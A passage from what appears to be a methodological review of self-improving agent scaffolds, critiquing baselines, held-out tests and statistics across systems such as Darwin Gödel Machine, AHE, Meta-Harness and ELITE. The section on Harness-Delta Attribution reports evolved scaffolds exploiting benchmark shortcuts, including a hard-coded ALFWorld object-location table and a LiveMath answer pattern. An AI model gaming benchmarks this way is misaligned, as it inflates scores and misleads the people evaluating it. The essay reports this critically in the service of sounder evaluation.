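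Harness scaling produced little that anyone could reuse. Wang and colleagues found that its edits mostly stored facts about the specific task. In a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, for example, the model wrote the dataset's configuration and column names into its own prompt. Such a scaffold is close to a page of notes for the next attempt, so it makes sense that it did about as well as sequential refinement. When Wang and colleagues doubled the attempts to ten with Opus 4.6, the two methods effectively tied, with harness scaling at 90.5% and sequential refinement at 89.6%.

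### New tasks

To test whether an evolved scaffold helps on new tasks, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final score. The average on the 34 held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A longer, ten-round run with Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points.

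They conclude that harness evolution overfits severely. Their figures don't quite show this, because the evolved scaffold's single-attempt score had risen by only 2.1 points even on the tasks that guided the search, which left little gain to lose on the held-out tasks. The held-out set is also small. With one attempt per task, a comparison on 34 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. Repeating it over two runs and three models reduces this to perhaps 3 to 6 points, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement of 5 points.

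With GPT-5.4, AHE gained 7.3 points in the original paper, from 69.7% to 77.0%, but only 2.7 points in the re-evaluation, from 75.9% to 78.6%. The starting scores differ more than the final scores. Wang and colleagues used the repaired tasks and let the model write up to 128,000 tokens per turn, whereas Lin and colleagues had allowed 32,000. Either change could have helped the starting agent more than the evolved one, which may have learned to work around faulty tasks or short token limits. If so, part of the original gain again depended on a low starting score. Running the original evolved scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would test this.

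The re-evaluation also left out AHE's "explore agent", which looks through public coding agents at the start and turns what it finds into reusable skills. Wang and colleagues disabled it because it could import scaffolds that people had already fitted to the benchmark. That makes sense for measuring what the loop discovers by itself, but it means they didn't test AHE as published. They also didn't run Meta-Harness, which started from stronger agents.

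Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, did test Meta-Harness, along with AHE and a third method, SkillOpt, which edits only a file of written advice. They divide the gain on the search tasks into three parts:

final − start = shortcuts + extra computation + remainder

To measure the effect of the shortcuts, they remove any code or instructions that exploit a quirk of the benchmark and see how far the score falls. To measure the effect of the extra computation, they let the starting agent use as many model calls per task as the evolved one, for instance by voting among several answers. The gain that remains after subtracting both effects is the most that a better scaffold could account for.

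In 21 combinations of method, model and benchmark with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, leaving about a third attributable to neither. These shares varied widely between benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the scaffolds that Meta-Harness evolved for the two smallest models solved every search task without calling the model. One of these scaffolds contained a table of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object.

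These scaffolds also scored nearly perfectly on held-out ALFWorld tasks, so a held-out test alone would have made them look excellent. LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, had a similar flaw. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and that option is right every time. All three methods found this pattern. One evolved agent, running a very small model, answered 53 of 53 held-out questions of this kind correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. The missing baseline is a rule that picks this option whenever it appears, which would score at least 60% on the search questions.

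On SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues found few shortcuts. Meta-Harness gained 8.3 and 12.5 points with two Qwen models, and they attributed the whole gain to the remainder, the part not explained by shortcuts. Yet both evolved agents did worse than their starting agents on held-out tasks. The remainder can evidently include luck and overfitting that nobody can identify in the code, so measuring it doesn't replace a held-out test.

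Choosing the scaffold on a separate set of tasks raised Meta-Harness's held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in 6.

Neither Lee's team nor Lin's seems to have replied directly to Wang and colleagues, but Lee co-authored RRSI, a method from September 2026. Ding and colleagues describe it as constraining which scaffolds a search proposes and selects, to reduce overfitting. Other researchers have changed their tests. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, reports the score on the other 450, and runs AHE under the same conditions. *HERO* (2026), a paper on generating programs, reruns Meta-Harness with a fixed limit on attempts and keeps the starting scaffold if no candidate beats it.

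### Games, with stronger starting scaffolds

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench, since a Bash tool and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve. They therefore tested on long games, this time starting with well-developed scaffolds. They said this was to rule out "merely recovering design choices that are already standard practice".

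ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score for each level it completes is

min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of a point. The scaffold was VISTA, which people designed for these games. VISTA gives the model images, tools for inspecting them, and two memory files in which it records what it has learned. Wang and colleagues compared three versions, along with the model developers' own coding agents:

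| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA with its memory files switched off | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA as published | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, with the agent also writing tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

(Skills are written instructions that the agent can look up, and hooks are rules that run automatically after certain events.)

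The abstract's headline is an 80% improvement. It compares the last version with the one whose memory was off, a rise of 79% for Opus 4.8 and 81% for GPT-5.6 Terra. With the published VISTA as the reference agent, the two rises split like this:

77.5 − 43.3 = (59.3 − 43.3) + (77.5 − 59.3) = 16.0 + 18.2

38.2 − 21.1 = (25.9 − 21.1) + (38.2 − 25.9) = 4.8 + 12.3

The improvement over the published scaffold is 31% for Opus 4.8 and 47% for GPT-5.6 Terra. VISTA with its memory off did no better than plain Claude Code when Opus 4.8 was playing.

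Wang and colleagues switch the memory off because the agent writes the memory files while it plays, which they count as changing the scaffold. The version without memory, in which nothing can change, is a sensible control for testing whether adapting during a game helps. But VISTA's creators designed the memory files and the tools for using them, so a claim to have improved on a state-of-the-art scaffold has to use the complete scaffold as its baseline. The paper's table does include the figures for it.

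The smaller gains are still impressive. Opus 4.8 scored higher than with the published VISTA in 15 games, lower in 6 and the same in 4. Its gain was 18.2 points, with a standard error of about 6 points based on the differences between games. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 12.3 points, also with a standard error of about 6, but two games account for over 60% of that gain. In one of them, turning on VISTA's memory had lowered the score from 71.8 to 8.8, so a single game's score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the scaffold's quality.

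The logs make it more believable that the new tools mattered. In the other game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols. With only the memory files, it misjudged the symbols' size and spent 1,320 actions on the second level trying combinations without success. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols pixel by pixel and another that compared them in every rotation and reflection. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

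Stronger models may not need this help. VISTA's creators report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5, and Wang and colleagues deliberately chose models that left room for improvement.

The second set of games comes from EdgeBench. In each of five games, the agent writes a program that plays the game, submits it for scoring and revises it over 12 hours. The starting scaffolds were Claude Code for Opus 4.8 and Codex for GPT-5.4, with no features disabled. The baseline was the same scaffold, left unchanged for the same 12 hours, so any gain is an improvement over the full starting scaffold.

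| Game | Opus 4.8, fixed | Opus 4.8, rewritten | GPT-5.4, fixed | GPT-5.4, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon Crawl | 17.1 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| NetHack | 44.3 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Theme park | 38.4 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| Transport company | 53.5 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Battle tactics | 88.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| Mean of the five games | 48.3 | 54.7 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

The design is the cleanest in the paper, but five games are too few to support firm conclusions. The gains of 6.4 and 3.9 points are about 2 and 1.5 standard errors, respectively. The largest gain on a single game, 17 points on NetHack with Opus 4.8, didn't recur with GPT-5.4.

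In both sets of games, the agent changed its scaffold for one game at a time. The results therefore support adapting a scaffold during a long task, but they don't show whether a search can produce one scaffold that works better on many tasks.

### Earlier workflow search and majority voting

Before researchers evolved whole scaffolds, they searched for workflows, which are programs that combine several model calls. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024), a model writes new agents in code and learns from the scores of earlier ones. *AFlow* (2024) explores a tree of possible workflows. For questions with short answers, the simple alternative is majority voting, which means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. It needs no grader, so it can be used on new questions.

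*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic methods, including ADAS and AFlow, with a vote among five answers. On most combinations of model and benchmark, voting did as well or better. The clear exceptions were hard mathematics questions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The workflows suggest why. Seven of 14 workflows that AFlow produced ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven scored below the five-answer vote. *AFlow* had presented the system's discovery of "ensemble-like structures" as a sign that it could design workflows independently. The system did find a useful idea without being told, but majority voting was already a standard baseline.

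*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) adds a test on new questions. It used ADAS, another search method called ShinkaEvolve, and random sampling of scaffolds to design agents for the AIME mathematics competition. Agents were chosen using the 2024 questions and tested on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two sets for every searched scaffold, and by about 5% for majority voting. The 2025 questions may be harder, but that would affect majority voting too. The searched scaffolds' additional fall is what one would expect from picking the top scorer among many candidates, because a top score is partly luck.

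A search may also do poorly when other researchers rerun it because it doesn't suit the model they use. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) ran ADAS and AFlow alongside majority voting and found that AFlow's instructions to the model doing the search didn't work well with other models.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also compared the automatic methods with a system they designed by hand. They created financial puzzles in which a model must find prices in long tables and work out which investor reached a target first. With GPT-5, majority voting solved 57.0% of the puzzles, and the best automatic method solved about 63%. The hand-designed system, which used separate agents for lookup and calculation and ordinary code to coordinate them, solved 96.5%. It had an unfair advantage because its designers had also designed the puzzles, but its score shows that even the best automatic method could have gained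 over 30 points from a better arrangement of the same model.

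## Which comparison each kind of claim needs

Across the agent systems, the reported improvements over the starting agent range from about 2 points to 71. The range is about −5 points to at most 12 when the comparison is with the best known hand-designed reference. The scores below are percentages, with the Hyperagents scores multiplied by 100.

| System | Benchmark and model | Start | Final | Best same-model reference | Gain beyond the reference | Held-out tasks? |
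|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 (OpenHands) | −1.0 | no |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 | GAP: Aider's score appears only in a plot | unknown | mostly |
| SICA | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 53 | 53 (OpenHands) | 0 | no |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini | 53.2 | 61.4 | 59.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 1.6 | no |
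| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Lite, 207 tasks, GPT-5 mini | 34.8 | 40.1 | 39.6 (SWE-agent) | 0.5 | yes |
| Hyperagents | Paper review, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 (AI-Scientist-v2) | 8.0 | yes |
| Hyperagents | Robot rewards | 6.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 (default reward) | 2.4 | yes |
| Live-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 76.2 (Google's scaffold) | 1.2 | no prior search |
| Meta-Harness | Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 81.8 (ForgeCode, not reproduced) | −5.4 | no |
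| AHE | Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 77.0 | 71.9 (Codex) | 5.1 | no |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7 | 83.3 | GAP: only its own starting agent | at most 11.7 | yes |
| ModularRSI | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 73.4 | 76.4 | GAP: only its own starting agent | at most 3.0 | yes |

Some of the reference scores come from other test setups or larger sets of tasks, so differences of a point or two mean little. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, which had the two largest gains on SWE-bench, ended with about the same scores as OpenHands.

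### Six claims and their comparisons

How much a missing reference matters depends on what the researchers claim.

| Claim | A comparison that supports it | A comparison that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The loop improves its starting agent | Both agents, rerun on held-out tasks | The best score from the search against the starting score |
| 2. Self-modification adds something over a fixed modifier | The same search with a fixed editor and equal spending, several runs of each | The final agent against the starting agent |
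| 3. The result matches hand-designed agents | A competent reference agent with the same model, tasks and limits, on enough tasks to reveal a real shortfall | A near-tie on 50 tasks, or with different models |
| 4. The result beats them | The best available rival after equal tuning, on held-out tasks | An untuned rival, or a score copied from a leaderboard |
| 5. The gain carries over to new tasks or models | Starting and final agents, both run in the new setting | The final agent's score alone |
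| 6. The system gets better at improving itself | Early and late improvers working on the same agent, with the same information and budget | A rising curve of benchmark scores |

### Improvement over the start

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent clearly improved on its starting agent, since it also did much better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used to select it. SICA's agent improved too, though luck probably inflated the reported 36-point gain. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain on unseen tasks is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues re-evaluated AHE and found an average gain of zero on held-out tasks, but their test could have missed a gain of 5 points.

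An improvement can also depend on the order of the tasks. Ye and colleagues tested agents that save lessons while working through WebArena, whose usual order tends to go from easy tasks to hard ones. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in that order but lost 4.5 points on average in shuffled orders. Users' requests don't arrive sorted by difficulty, so a claim about ordinary use needs results from shuffled orders.

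### What self-modification adds

The main evidence for self-modification in the Darwin Gödel Machine is its SWE-bench score of 50.0%, against 39.0% when the starting agent made every edit. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of both searches. On average, a modification raised the score by 1.1 points when agents edited themselves and lowered it by 0.7 points when the starting agent made the edits. That difference is only about one standard error.

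He also simulated the searches using modifications that had no effect on average, so any rise in scores came from the system building on lucky successes. In the median run, the best agent scored 51% with self-editing and 44% with the fixed editor, close to the real results. With self-editing, 90% of runs fell between 37% and 65%, and with the fixed editor, between 31% and 59%, so an 11-point gap between one run of each could easily be chance. The simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it shows that selection could have produced the rise but doesn't rule out other explanations.

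*SelfSearch* (2026) reports smaller differences for another self-improving coding agent. Keeping the original agent as the editor lowered average success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model.

Another useful figure is the share of the improvement that came after the system first modified itself. *Organon* (2026), which describes a self-modifying agent for scientific discovery, reports this for each run. In seven runs, nothing beat the starting program until the agent had revised itself. But some early failures were basic. In one run, the components that wrote candidates had no information about the required output format, much like the first Hyperagents reviewer. In other runs, the starting program was so weak that the first few candidates closed most of the gap. For example, a circle-packing program went from a score of 0.96 to 2.60 within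 three attempts.

### Matching and beating human design

By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could be about 8 points worse than OpenHands or 6 points better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's one-task lead over SWE-agent is about as uncertain. Both results support a claim that the agent matches one public agent to within several points. SICA's result, based on 50 tasks, is uncertain by about 14 points either way, which is too much to support such a claim.

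The Darwin Gödel Machine also had some human guidance about what to fix. According to He, some SWE-bench iterations started from a goal the designers had written instead of a failed task. The three goals were to solve problems with empty patches (fixes with no changes), stochasticity (randomness) and context length. From He's probabilities, I calculate that between 25% and 58% of iterations would start this way, depending on the parent agent's faults.

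Three of the six modifications in the best agent (starting over after an empty fix, writing several candidate fixes, and summarising long conversations) address the same problems as the designers' goals. The logs should show whether those modifications came from the goals. The goals may not have helped much, because modifications that started from them raised the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for the others.

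The clearest win over a hand-designed scaffold comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, but there the agent adapted its scaffold to each game separately.

ELITE has the best evidence that a search can design a better general-purpose agent. Its final agent solved 14 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, out of about 160 across three benchmarks, a difference of more than two standard errors. The search had not used any of these tasks to choose between agents. However, the result comes from one run, and mini-SWE-agent is a minimal agent that nobody tuned for the comparison. I would therefore count ELITE as beating one competent agent, but I would not count any of the searches as beating the best agent that people can design.

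### Gains on new tasks and models

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, but Zhang and colleagues found that the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

To show that a gain carried over to a new benchmark, a paper needs to report the starting agent's score on that benchmark too. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 27.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a newer set of tasks, where the previous best was 24.7%. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence of transfer, but the comparison leaves out the starting agent, so we can't tell how much the search contributed.

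Choosing agents by their benchmark scores may even reduce transfer to other benchmarks. Ren and colleagues tried a version of ELITE that kept whichever of its seven new agents scored best on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, instead of merging their changes. Its final score was higher than standard ELITE's on SWE-bench Pro (91.7% versus 85.6%), but lower on SWE-bench Verified (70.0% versus 73.3%) and Polyglot (62.0% versus 69.3%). They ran this version only once, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

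Ren and colleagues cite a warning that predates these systems, from Kapoor and colleagues' *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), that repeatedly optimising on a fixed set of tasks can produce adaptations to that benchmark. The 2026 re-evaluation of AHE recommends using separate tasks for searching and final testing, and comparing the results with simpler ways of using the same number of attempts.

### Getting better at improvement

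If the Darwin Gödel Machine got better at improving itself, its better agents should have made better modifications. One test of this measured each parent's score on one half of the tasks and the effect of its modification on the other half, so that a parent's lucky results couldn't make its modification look bad. Better parents didn't make better modifications. The estimated slope was −0.15, with an interval from −0.35 to +0.02.

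He also checked whether modifications fixed the particular failures that had prompted them. They fixed 12 of 145 such failures (8.3%), compared with 11.6% of the parents' other failures, so there is no sign that basing a modification on a particular failure helped to fix it. The modifications could still have been useful, since they were meant to be general improvements.

Self-editing agents produced working agents more often than the fixed editor did, which supports the more limited claim that they became better at changing code without breaking it. The logs couldn't show much improvement in the ideas for changes, because a separate model, o1, proposed them throughout.

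*Hyperagents* has stronger evidence from its transferred meta agents, but those agents could read earlier test results and the original meta agent couldn't. A fair comparison would give both the same access to results and the same amount of experience. *Agent Plasticity* proposes measuring how efficiently an agent turns experience into gains on held-out tasks, which would distinguish learning faster from practising longer.

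### Why points from different starts can't be ranked

A gain of 10 points means something different at 20% than at 80%, where it removes half of the remaining failures. One adjustment is to calculate the share of failures removed:

share removed = (final − start) / (100 − start)

| Run | Start (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
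| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 500 tasks | 53.2 | 61.4 | 8.2 | 17.5 |
| ELITE from mini-SWE-agent | 71.7 | 83.3 | 11.7 | 41.2 |
| ReasoningBank, original test | 46.7 | 53.9 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| ReasoningBank, stronger baseline | 54.8 | 56.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Hyperagents, maths grading from the initial agent | 0.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Hyperagents, maths grading from ProofAutoGrader | 67.0 | 70.0 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

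The Darwin Gödel Machine gained more than twice as many points as ELITE but removed a slightly smaller share of failures. ReasoningBank's gain shrank between its two rows by more than the smaller room for improvement can explain.

This measure gives easy repairs the same weight as hard ones, and a badly built agent fails many tasks that any competent agent would solve, which are easy to repair. In the maths-grading rows, the search removed 61% of the initial agent's failures but still ended 6 points below ProofAutoGrader's starting score.

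Dividing the gain beyond the reference agent by the reference agent's failures corrects for this. The Darwin Gödel Machine then scores −2%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 4% and AHE 18%, although AHE's figure still comes from the tasks used in its search.

Both versions also count every failure as fixable. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would have removed 22% of the fixable failures instead of 17.5%. And both measure only the net change, which can hide many newly broken tasks. A typical Darwin Gödel Machine modification repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others.

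### The same search from three starting agents

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have used more than one starting agent but also changed other things. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's second run also had different tasks and a larger budget, and ELITE's second run used a different model. Ye and colleagues changed both the model and the scaffold. The re-evaluation of AHE used a minimal agent for command-line tasks and well-developed scaffolds for games.

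The Hyperagents maths-grading experiment comes closest to varying only the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues ran the search on one task from the initial agent, from agents evolved on other tasks, and from ProofAutoGrader. Starting from the agents evolved on other tasks gave a higher median score than starting from the initial agent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The run from ProofAutoGrader also used a transferred meta agent, so the starting grader wasn't the only difference.

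A cleaner experiment would run one search from a weak, a standard and a strong agent. For coding, these could be the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, mini-SWE-agent and a more elaborate agent tuned for the chosen model. The model, search tasks, budget and selection rule would stay the same, and the final test would use several hundred held-out tasks. Suppose the three agents start at 20%, 50% and 60%. These invented results illustrate what different outcomes would mean:

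| Final from 20% | Final from 50% | Final from 60% | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60 | The search recovers standard design and adds nothing to it. |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | The search can reach strong human design but not exceed it, or the model has reached its limit on these tasks. |
| 68 | 68 | 68 | The search finds something new from any start. |
| 50 | 57 | 66 | The search improves competent agents, but from a weak start it spends its budget catching up. |
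| 68 | 55 | 61 | Existing designs get in the way, so a minimal start is better. |

The last result would justify starting with minimal agents. Running the fixed-editor version from each starting agent too would show whether self-editing still helps once the editor has decent tools.

Testing search methods only from a weak starting agent may not even distinguish between them. Ren and colleagues tested six variants of ELITE that kept its automatic checks, all starting from the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent, which scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The variants finished between 78.3% and 91.7%, and even the variant that tried only one modification per round reached 81.7%. When nearly any reasonable search gains about 20 points, much of that gain probably reflects the weakness of the starting agent more than the quality of the search.

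The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. If they vary as much as in He's simulation, researchers would need about 12 runs from each start for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The three real Darwin Gödel Machine runs on Polyglot varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, about five runs from each start would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

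Cheaper models make this affordable. Ren and colleagues estimate that a Darwin Gödel Machine run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $45 in model use, compared with $22,000 for the original. At that price, 36 runs would cost about $1,600. Adding the fixed-editor version would at most roughly double that, not counting the final tests.

### Must early research beat the best rival?

Someone could object that comparing every new method with the best existing agent would discourage research on how self-improvement works. A new search method may be interesting long before it produces good agents. Researchers studying archives or parent selection can learn a lot by comparing versions that start from the same simple agent.

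I agree that such papers shouldn't have to beat OpenHands, and a claim that an archive helps doesn't need a comparison with a hand-designed agent. But they can report a reference score with little effort, whether or not they beat it, and readers can then see whether the search is operating below or above the level of ordinary design. The starting agent can also affect conclusions about the process, as it may have done in the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-editor test, so a second, competent starting agent would be useful even in a paper that makes no claim about human design.

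### Rivals that nobody can rerun

Proprietary agents can be hard to use as baselines because their developers may not disclose the model, the number of attempts or the prompts, and the product can change between the leaderboard entry and the comparison. For example, it would be unreasonable to require Lee and colleagues to match ForgeCode's score, which they couldn't reproduce.

Researchers can sometimes rerun a product even when its code is closed. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran Claude Code and Codex in their game experiments, with chosen models and a fixed time budget. When researchers can run a product, they should record its version and date, as Ren and colleagues did for mini-SWE-agent (version 2.4.6, the latest release at the time).

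When researchers can't reproduce the highest published score, they should compare against the best rival they can run and report the higher published score beside it. They can then claim to beat the best agent they could reproduce. Meta-Harness could make that claim about Terminus-KIRA, but only for tasks that its search had used.
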